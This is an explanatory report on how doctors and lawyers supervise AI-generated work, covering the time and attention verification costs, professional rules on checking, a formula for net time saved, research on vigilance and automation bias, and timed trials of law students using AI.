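# Expert oversight of automated decisions in healthcare and legal work: the burden on supervisors and the time it saves

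## What expert supervisors do, and how their burden is measured

In expert oversight of automated decisions, a licensed professional checks work that a computer system has produced. In healthcare, such systems write visit notes, draft replies to patients and mark suspicious areas on scans. In law, they search for cases, sort documents and draft contracts and court papers. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024.

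A system is called "human in the loop" when a person must review or approve its output before it takes effect. The expert supervisor is the professional who reviews the output and remains answerable for the result. The verification burden is the time and mental effort the supervisor spends checking whether an output is right and correcting it if it isn't. Whether the system is worth having depends partly on the net time it saves, which is the time the task takes unaided minus the time spent setting up the system, reviewing and correcting its output, and repairing errors the supervisor missed. A tool that writes a document in seconds can therefore still save almost no time overall.

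A family doctor who uses an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, checks the draft before signing it because her signature makes her responsible for the note. If the dose of a blood-pressure tablet looks wrong, she corrects it. If the draft records a normal chest examination, she has to think about whether she listened to the patient's chest. She also has to notice what the scribe left out. The patient might have mentioned on the way to the door that her father had a stroke at fifty, and nothing on the screen would show that this was missing.

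A doctor checking a scribe's note relies mostly on her own memory of the visit. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who use scribes may recall fewer details than if they had written the note themselves. It bases this on the "generation effect", the finding that people remember what they produce better than what they only read. This is an inference from psychology rather than a measurement of doctors, but weaker recall would make errors in the note harder to catch.

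A litigator checking an AI-drafted brief has a different job. Suppose the brief cites thirty cases. Some may be hallucinations, meaning content that an AI system states as fact but that is invented or unsupported. For each citation, the lawyer may have to confirm that the case exists, is still good law and supports the point in the brief, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI*. A database search shows within seconds whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the point usually means reading the decision. At ten minutes a case, thirty citations take five hours. Unlike the doctor, the lawyer can look up the truth, but neither gets much help with omissions. A brief that leaves out the other side's leading case can still pass a check of every citation.

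### Forms of supervision

In both scenes, the professional approves each output before anyone uses it, which is the most familiar form of supervision. The burden grows with the number of outputs, because the professional must read each one at least once, including the correct ones.

In alert systems, a program monitors scans, prescriptions or vital signs and interrupts the clinician when something crosses a threshold, for example when a patient seems at risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The clinician then decides whether to act. Clinicians have less to read, but they can't choose when they are interrupted, and they begin to neglect warnings when most need no action, which is called alert fatigue. They also check only the cases the system flagged, so a case it wrongly passed over gets no check unless someone reads the rest independently.

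In batch review, the supervisor checks a stack of outputs some time after the system produced them. A senior doctor might read a week of automated triage decisions on Friday afternoon, for example. Batching spares the reviewer from constantly switching between tasks. If the decisions have already taken effect, however, the review can only limit the damage, and the reviewer has to work from the file without seeing the patient. In selective review, experts examine only some outputs, chosen by risk or at random. A law firm might have software sort 100,000 documents for a lawsuit and have lawyers read a few thousand of the discarded ones to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

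Strictly speaking, a system has a human in the loop only if it holds each output back until a person has dealt with it. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth's essay on the psychology of supervision, traces this distinction to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who set out ten levels of control for partly autonomous undersea vehicles in the late 1970s. In the middle of their scale, the computer acts only if the human approves; two steps further on, it acts and then reports what it did. Whatever it calls the arrangement, an organisation that switches from approving each output to reviewing a weekly batch has moved from the first of these levels to the second.

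Hallsworth also argues that supervisors face two opposite problems, exhaustion from having too much to inspect and fading attention from having too little, and that the remedies nearly conflict. The form of supervision probably influences which problem they face. A doctor who corrects every other note has plenty to do, while one approving the two-hundredth faultless note of the month has to stay alert without any visible reward.

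### Why these professionals must check

The main obstacle to a hospital letting the scribe file its own notes is that doctors and lawyers practise under licences and answer personally for their work. A medical board can discipline a doctor over a false record, and a patient harmed by the error can sue for malpractice. Blaming the software is a weak defence for a doctor who signed the record. AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises what the system produces. Some US states go further for particular decisions. California, for example, requires that a licensed clinician make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

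Lawyers have more detailed rules. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national body of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because the states write the binding rules, but most states base theirs on the association's model. Competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot reliably do, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Candour forbids them to make false statements of law or fact to a court, so they need to check citations before filing. Supervision requires senior lawyers to set policies on AI and train the people who work under them.

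Opinion 512, from the legal profession's ethics committee, allows selective review in some cases. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller subset and found its summaries accurate.

The opinion also limits lawyers who charge by the hour to billing for time they actually spend. Someone who takes 15 minutes to enter information into a drafting tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved or, ordinarily, for learning how to use it. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on verification, fees and the supervision of automated systems. According to Droit-inc's *IA : le barreau de New York interdit de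 facturer le temps économisé* (2026), a lawyer who finishes in 20 minutes a task that used to take 200 cannot bill for the 200, but can bill for writing prompts and for reviewing, verifying and correcting the results. The American Bar Association thinks it may be unreasonable to keep the same flat fee when AI makes the work much quicker, but under the New York guidelines, efficiency alone does not oblige a lawyer to lower it.

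These rules affect the evidence as well as clients. A law firm that bills by the hour is paid for verification and loses revenue when it saves time, so it has little financial reason to find the quickest safe way of checking.

California has gone furthest in setting by statute how much checking is required. Its Senate Bill 574, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, forbids attorneys to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), attorneys must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI output in general. For court papers, an attorney responsible for the filing must have personally verified every citation, whether it came from a chatbot, a paralegal or an old brief. Checking a sample is therefore not enough, however reliable the research tool becomes. Mondaq reads the rule to mean that the attorney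 cannot rely solely on someone else's check. Arnold & Porter's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) adds that firms normally share responsibility for violations of the citation rule.

The extent of this duty is still in dispute. An earlier draft of the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any AI output. In June, after public comment, the drafters replaced this with a duty to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of AI use, and kept an explicit duty to verify cited authorities. The change could save lawyers many hours, since the earlier wording, read literally, would have covered even a brainstormed list of arguments that the lawyer threw away.

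In Europe, the general rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hallsworth is therefore wrong that the Act is silent on overseers' skills, though his point about how long anyone can keep paying attention stands. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on the companies that build the systems does not adequately address design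 and context as causes of the bias.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the date for most stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

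The coverage is also narrower than people often assume. The stand-alone list, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. In the justice category, the European Commission's examples in AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* are tools for courts, such as software that drafts judgments. They do not include software that lawyers use to draft clients' briefs, so for most practising lawyers the duty to check will continue to come from professional rules.

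### Measuring the burden

No standard instrument for measuring verification burden is in common use. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals and found that none had measured it with a validated questionnaire. Researchers instead measure related quantities, each of which misses part of the burden.

The simplest measure of burden is stopwatch time. An observer, or a timer in a laboratory, records how long a task takes with and without the system. One well-known study of this kind found that physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. Timing captures reading as well as typing, which matters when the work is mostly reading. But it is expensive, and people may work more carefully when observed. It also misses work that comes after the task, such as a phone call three weeks later to sort out a wrong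 dose.

System logs are automatic records of what users did in a software system and for how long. They cover thousands of clinicians for months at almost no cost and don't rely on anyone's memory. But they record on-screen activity, and many record systems stop counting after a period without clicks or keystrokes, so a doctor who sits still and thinks about whether a draft is right can be recorded as idle. Logs therefore capture editing well but may largely miss careful reading that leads to no change. Lawyers' closest equivalent is the time sheet, which they fill in themselves for billing, often in six-minute units.

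After-hours work is the part of the load done in the evenings and on weekends. The same study of the office day found one to two hours of record-keeping each evening. Researchers usually measure after-hours work by counting logged activity outside clinic hours, so the result depends on how they define those hours. This method may count a doctor who starts at six in the morning by choice as overworked, but miss one who runs late all day because they finish notes between patients.

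Time is a poor measure of strain, so many studies ask people about it directly. The usual tool for measuring cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands at a given moment, is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the US space agency developed for pilots and other operators. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. The full version weights these six ratings by their importance to the task, but many researchers skip the weighting. The Physician Task Load Index, a short form for physicians, typically keeps only mental demand, physical demand, time demand and effort, and adds the ratings up to a score between 0 and 400. Leaving out frustration is a drawback here, because correcting a machine's prose may well raise frustration while lowering effort. Versions also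 use different scales, so a ten-point drop in one study may not be equivalent to a ten-point drop in another.

A deeper problem with all versions of NASA-TLX is that supervisors who check thoroughly and find it easy give low ratings, but so do those who barely check. A lower score is therefore an improvement only if supervisors still find the errors.

Burnout scales measure lasting exhaustion and detachment from work, which change slowly. The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the oldest in wide use. The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index and the Mini-Z are shorter and common in US hospitals. Because these scales cover a person's whole working life, staffing, pay and a bad flu season all affect the score, and a real saving of ten minutes a day may be too small to detect.

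The last measure, errors caught, is the closest to the purpose of oversight. In an experiment, researchers can plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers find and how often they "correct" something that was right. In ordinary practice, the mistakes aren't known in advance. A hospital knows how many drafts its doctors changed, but it learns about a missed error only if someone happens to notice it later.

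### Reading the studies

How much a result on any of these measures can prove depends on the study's design. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without the system, so the groups differ, on average, only in that respect. A before-and-after study compares the same people before and after they start using the system, and attributes any change to it.

A before-and-after study can make a tool appear to reduce burnout when burnout was already falling. Gong and colleagues cite figures showing that burnout among clinicians fell from a peak of 62.8% in 2021 to about 45% in 2023, before the large scribe deployments of 2024 and 2025. Any tool that a hospital introduced in 2021 and evaluated two years later would probably have appeared to reduce burnout. People who volunteer to try a new tool first also tend to expect to like it. Most of the scribe studies in the review enrolled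 such volunteers and rarely followed them for more than three months.

Gong and colleagues pooled three studies of AI scribes and found that work exhaustion scores fell by 0.35 points on average, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.58 to a fall of 0.12. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. This interval excludes zero, so the average effect in those studies was probably real. Their prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, ran from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. A hospital that buys a scribe could therefore see a large improvement, no change, or slightly more exhausted doctors.

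## Theory: when checking costs less than doing the work

Seven quantities determine how much time a supervised system saves on a task. T is the time the task takes unaided, S the time spent setting up the system, and R the time spent reviewing its output. The other four concern errors. The chance that an output contains an error is p, and m is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. Correcting an error that the reviewer finds takes K minutes. Repairing the damage from one that gets through takes L minutes, usually later and often at someone else's expense. Then:

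Net time saved = T − [S + R + p(1−m)K + pmL]

The supervisor spends S and R on every output, including the correct ones. K applies only to the fraction p(1−m) of outputs that contain an error the reviewer finds, and L only to the fraction pm that contain one the reviewer misses.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a specialist needs 30 minutes to write a letter to a patient's family doctor. With a drafting tool, she spends 2 minutes on instructions. One draft in five contains an error, which takes 15 minutes to fix once she finds it. She can skim the draft in 8 minutes and miss a quarter of the errors, or check it against the patient's file in 14 minutes and miss one in twenty. A missed error takes 120 minutes to deal with, perhaps for phone calls and a repeat appointment, or 600 minutes if it leads to something worse.

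| Review and cost of a missed error | Setup | Review | Correcting found errors | Repairing missed errors | Total | Saved against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, L = 120 | 2 | 8 | 2.25 | 6 | 18.25 | 11.75 |
| Quick, L = 600 | 2 | 8 | 2.25 | 30 | 42.25 | −12.25 |
| Careful, L = 120 | 2 | 14 | 2.85 | 1.2 | 20.05 | 9.95 |
| Careful, L = 600 | 2 | 14 | 2.85 | 6 | 24.85 | 5.15 |

If a missed error takes two hours to fix, skimming saves slightly more time than careful checking. If it takes ten hours, skimming takes longer overall than writing every letter by hand, while careful checking still saves five minutes. Careful checking is the better choice when a missed error takes more than 165 minutes to fix.

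On most days the specialist wouldn't notice any of this. With a quick review, she spends 10 minutes on a typical letter that used to take 30, so she will feel that the tool saves her 20. One letter in twenty needs repair, but only weeks later, and a colleague may be the one who does it.

The formula assumes that unaided work has no errors, which biases the comparison against the tool. If one in fifty of the specialist's own letters contained a serious mistake, and each mistake led to 600 minutes of lost time, unaided writing would take an average of 42 minutes a letter with that time included, about the same as quick review. L also counts only time, and converting the harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose into minutes requires a value judgment.

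### When errors become rare

Suppose the tool improves until only one draft in fifty contains an error, so p falls from 0.2 to 0.02. With careful review and L at 120, the total falls from 20.05 minutes to 16.4. This tenfold cut in errors saves the specialist less than four minutes a letter. A flawless tool would save her only another 0.4 minutes, because she would still spend 2 minutes on instructions and 14 on review.

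She can save more only by reading less, so it matters what the reading is worth. If nobody checks, the cost is S + pL. Subtracting the cost with review from this shows that review pays for itself in time only when

p(1−m)(L−K) > R

because each error the reviewer catches replaces a cost of L with a cost of K. In the original example with L at 120, quick review prevents 15.75 minutes of later work and takes 8. Once p has fallen to 0.02, it prevents about 1.6 minutes and still takes 8. Even if a missed error costs 600 minutes, quick review barely breaks even, and careful review takes 14 minutes to prevent 11. As tools improve, then, a professional may have to spend most of the remaining time on checks that no longer pay for themselves in time. California's rule that a lawyer must personally verify every citation in a court paper has this effect by design, since the duty does not shrink as the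 tool gets better.

Without such a rule, organisations are tempted to stop checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an economic model in which the cost of producing output falls faster than the cost of having people check it. In the model, this gap pushes organisations to use output that nobody has verified, while hidden risks build up. The prediction depends on assumed cost curves, but the inequality above leads to a similar conclusion.

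L also rarely falls entirely on the person who decides how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. Its expression for the value of checking has the same form as the inequality. It multiplies the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it and by what a correction is worth to the worker after the cost of redoing the task, then subtracts the cost of checking. The institution puts a different value on success and failure, so a choice that is sensible for the worker can be bad for the institution.

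Suppose a missed error takes up 600 minutes of people's time in total, but only 120 of those minutes fall on the specialist who signed the letter. Counting only her own time, skimming saves an average of 11.75 minutes per letter and careful checking saves 9.95, so she skims. Counting everyone's time, each letter she skims loses an average of 12.25 minutes. This can happen even if she is not lazy, overworked or biased.

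Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can determine whether a worker delegates a job or does it by hand. In their model, the gain from delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Better AI can lower the quality of some workers' results, because it leads them to check less.

Professional discipline counters this by making the supervisor bear more of L. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers continue to check AI-drafted briefs because court penalties for failing to check outweigh the burden of checking. Courts still find invented citations, though, so the penalties evidently don't persuade every lawyer to check.

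It is hard to put real numbers into the formula. Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, notes in *From Process to Evidence* that risk analysts describe a failure by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. These correspond to p, L and m. Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured only the frequency of errors, for particular tools at particular moments. A law firm that wants to know whether quick review is safe therefore has to guess how severe the errors are and how likely someone is to catch them in time.

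### Why the share of missed errors changes

In the worked example, m is fixed for each kind of review. In practice, it depends on how reliable the system is, how long the reviewer has been checking, and how much of the work the reviewer still does personally.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors and works faster than a person can, because the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

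Automation also leaves operators less able to take over. Without use, manual skills fade and knowledge becomes harder to recall, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system doesn't have it. In the formula, automation gradually raises K and m, and probably T.

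*Ironies of Automation*, which argues from other people's studies, cites Ephrath's 1980 report that computer help had lowered a system's performance. The operator still made the decisions, so checking the computer was extra work, and R was added to T instead of replacing it. A doctor who forms her own diagnosis and then also has to deal with the computer's is in the same position.

Bainbridge's best-known claim, drawn from research on the vigilance decrement, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he had observers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional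 double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so policies of reminding staff to check carefully may not help much.

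However, calling it "impossible" to stay attentive for more than half an hour is an overstatement. One study cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* found that detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers might become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or they might demand more certainty before reporting one. Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and Klein and Feltmate also suggest that people might simply stop attending for a while. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, some recent studies find that caution and lapses of attention predict the decline better than a reduced ability to identify targets does. If so, tired reviewers could still recognise errors when looking for them, and feedback might help. But most reviewers lack feedback, because hospitals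 seldom learn which errors their doctors missed.

Mackworth's observers also had a harder task than a doctor checking a draft note, because the double step vanished at once while the note stays on the screen. Research on searching for rare targets is a closer match to the doctor's task. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained people looking for targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security officers. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis,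 Hout and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to drifting attention.

Most remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher, and the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. Planting errors in a doctor's drafts might therefore keep her alert, but it might also lead her to make more needless corrections, and she would spend time on the planted errors.

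In the worked example, suppose for illustration that when errors become ten times rarer, the careful reviewer's miss rate rises fourfold, from 5% to 20%. Missed errors per thousand letters still fall from 10 to 4, so patients are better off. But the specialist now catches 16 errors instead of 190, while still spending 14 minutes reading each letter. Her reading time per error caught therefore rises from 74 minutes to more than 14 hours. The decline in attention is no reason to prefer a worse tool, but it makes an already time-consuming check less effective.

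#### Automation bias and situation awareness

Reviewers can miss a system's errors even when they are paying attention. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all of it. High workload, complex tasks and time pressure make the bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. A related habit, automation complacency, appears when people stop catching errors in a system that has usually been right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that it is worst when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift.

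The effect can make a supervised system worse than no system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which incorrect computer support increased prescribing errors by 86.6%, while correct support reduced them by 58.8%. Any estimate of m must therefore come from doctors who have the system's wrong answer in front of them, not from doctors working alone.

Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what matters for the task in one's surroundings, much like the picture of the plant that Bainbridge's operator has. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people lose it when they move from doing work to approving it. The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who approve one request after another stop paying close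 attention and take convenient shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. This is a position paper that relies partly on developers' self-reports, so it gives no rate at which oversight decays. It does suggest that a measurement of m in a tool's first month may be too optimistic for its third year.

### The verification-value paradox in law

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) applies a simpler version of this accounting to lawyers, defining the net value of an AI tool as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verifying its output. Yuvaraj, a legal academic at the University of Auckland, argues that generative AI has no connection to factual reality and that nobody can see how it reaches its answers. Lawyers owe duties of honesty to courts and clients, so they must verify whatever it produces. The paradox is that gains in efficiency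 bring a "correspondingly greater imperative" to verify, so the net value is often negligible.

The claim that checking legal work takes a long time is separate from the claim that it takes longer as the tools get more efficient, and the second doesn't follow from the accounting. A lawyer with thirty citations to verify has the same job whether the tool took ten seconds or ten minutes to produce them. Yuvaraj's reason for the second claim, given in the newspaper commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), is that the more lawyers trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become and the more they need to check. That would raise L, and a higher L does justify a longer review. In the worked example, though, raising L from 120 to 600 while the specialist checks carefully cuts the saving from about 10 minutes to about 5. With L at 600, the saving disappears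 once review takes about 19 minutes, a little under two-thirds of the time she needs to write the letter by hand.

For some legal work, review may well take that share of the time or more. Checking every citation does not reveal a controlling case that the draft leaves out. Williams argues that the only way to find one is to redo the work, so R approaches T. This goes slightly too far, since a specialist may know the leading cases and see at once that one is missing. A generalist who relies on the tool because the field is unfamiliar cannot do this. Checking the reasoning is also slow. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) breaks the verification of a scientific paper into steps such as locating the evidence for each claim, recovering unstated assumptions and checking that the evidence supports the claim. A judge's clerk, or the lawyer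 who signs a brief, has to do much the same.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example in which an AI tool does research that would normally take ten hours and returns 25 citations, which could take eight hours or more to check. Eight hours is about 19 minutes a case. At ten minutes a case, checking would take a little over four hours and the saving would be large, not counting time spent looking for authorities the tool missed. The example also poses a problem for the paradox, because a lawyer who researches by hand has to read the cases too, and the ten hours already include that reading.

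*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, makes a version of this objection, arguing that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. It also criticizes the paper for giving one paragraph to lawyers who draft contracts and never go to court, and for relying on dated studies of hallucination. It adds that lawyers have always verified junior colleagues' memos, so checking is part of the job rather than a paradox.

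The point about juniors is stronger than the critique suggests. If a partner would have reviewed a junior's memo anyway, the review time R largely cancels out of the comparison, and the firm saves most of the junior's hours. It doesn't cancel completely, because the partner can ask the junior whether she read the case, and the junior's career depends on the answer. If the person using the tool previously did the work alone, all of R is new.

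A British lawyer who replied under the article argued that searching for an invented case can take a long time precisely because the case doesn't exist, and that checking for what AI omits is as much of a burden as checking what it includes. The second argument is stronger, since a lawyer with a good database can quickly find out whether a case exists.

Slaw's critique claims that editing a draft of "60% quality" is faster than writing from scratch, but it offers no timings beyond a reference to an industry study. A draft that is 40% wrong could easily take longer to repair than to replace. The charge that Yuvaraj ignores differences between tasks is only partly fair. Yuvaraj concludes that the value will "often" be negligible, says that more important output needs more verification, and calls the paradox a hypothesis. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) sensibly distinguishes low-stakes tasks,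 which need little verification, from core legal work, which needs much more. The hypothesis is plausible for research that goes into a court filing and much weaker for, say, a first draft of a routine letter. Only timed comparisons of checking and doing the work can show which tasks it applies to.

### The speed of human decisions

Yuvaraj's argument depends on AI making mistakes. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a limit on the time AI can save that would remain even if it made none. If a system could instantly draft fifty perfect contract provisions, the company signing the contract would still need time to understand what they do and how they affect its interests. Judges likewise need time to decide cases, however quickly the parties write their briefs.

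If the model never makes errors, p is zero and the most anyone can save is T − S − R. In the careful version of the example, that is 14 minutes out of 30, so greater accuracy alone can't make the task twice as fast. When a contract is flawless, R is the time the reader spends learning what she is agreeing to, rather than looking for errors. A more accurate tool doesn't shorten that time, though a clearer draft might.

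Curl and colleagues add that savings on each task may not reduce the total work, because litigants compete and may both have to produce more if both can. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, and one legal scholar, Yonathan Arbel, predicts that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. If the specialist's letter were a court motion and each side filed twice as many, careful review at 20 minutes a motion would take 40 minutes instead of the original 30. The effect should be weak in work without an opposing side, such as estate planning. Some of the extra filings would also be worthwhile, since they would come from people who previously couldn't afford to go to court.

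The cap holds only if people insist on human involvement, an assumption that Curl and colleagues describe as "a normative position and not an empirical claim". Many Americans already accept privacy policies without reading them, which they attribute to weak bargaining power and the belief that reading wouldn't help, rather than to a general willingness to sign things unread. A client who is happy to trust a reliable tool would avoid the cap but lose whatever protection the reading gave.

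### Clinicians as the failsafe

In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on doctors to review AI output shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who cannot serve as a reliable failsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. That assumes clinicians can reliably detect the errors of a system whose workings are hidden while caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention.

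In their example, an endocrinologist sees a benign cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient could have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and they are liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

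These extra tasks belong in K. If they add 20 minutes to the 15 in the earlier example, K becomes 35 and the saving from quick review with L at 120 falls from 11.75 minutes to 8.75. The tasks have a more serious effect on the doctor's choice at that moment, which the average doesn't show. Disagreeing takes her 35 minutes now and carries some legal risk, while agreeing takes one click and leaves the other consequences to the patient and the biopsy clinic. A doctor who has correctly spotted the error may still let it through, so m can rise even when detection is perfect.

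The argument is strongest for diagnostic tools, where the system puts a competing opinion on the record. By contrast, correcting a wrong dose in a scribe's draft takes seconds and requires no justification. A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about review in general, that human oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a more constructive commentary, according to which oversight needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Giving clinicians that time means a larger R and therefore a smaller saving.

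There is also a case for less review. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone outperform people with access to the same systems on some complex medical reasoning tests, though it concedes that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. When this happens, reviewers must be replacing some right answers with wrong ones, and the formula doesn't account for this. With p at 0.02, L at 600 and careful review, catching errors prevents about 11 minutes of later work per output. A reviewer who introduced an error into one in fifty correct outputs would add nearly 12 minutes.

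## Controlled experiments and measured checking in legal work

Law professors, most of them at the University of Minnesota, have run three randomised experiments that timed law students doing legal work with and without generative AI. Students who used AI had to write prompts, read the output and fix what looked wrong before handing in the work, so their recorded times include at least some checking.

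### Timed trials with law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the earliest trial, from the summer of 2023. The 59 Minnesota students who completed it watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4, which was then one of the strongest models available, and did four tasks that a firm might give a junior lawyer: drafting a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a short contract between a homeowner and a painter, a page of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning. Half the students could use GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half for the handbook and the memo. The professors graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

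| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Change in time | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | −24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | −32% | +0.24 |
| Handbook section | 37 | 29 | −21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | −12% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 saved students a statistically significant amount of time on each of the four tasks, and about a fifth of the time overall. The change in quality was statistically significant only for the contract. The percentage of time saved was smallest for the memo, which required students to read four court cases. GPT-4 can shorten the writing, but a student who reads the cases properly spends as long on them as before.

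Fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time. On the complaint and the contract, GPT-4 improved the quality of the weakest students' work most and the best students' hardly at all. In a survey afterwards, before they knew their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped most. If practising lawyers can judge this equally well, they could avoid using AI where it saves little time.

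In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product that searches a collection of legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation). OpenAI and vLex, which makes Vincent, provided free access but no funding.

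The 127 participants, students from Minnesota and Michigan, did six tasks, such as writing a client email, analysing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, each student did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and graders scored the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

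LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) summarises the 2025 draft that gives the detailed figures. On five of the six tasks, Vincent cut the time by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Unlike GPT-4, both tools also clearly improved quality. The gains were on four of the six tasks, and ranged from 8% to 15% with Vincent and from 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Neither improved the non-disclosure agreement.

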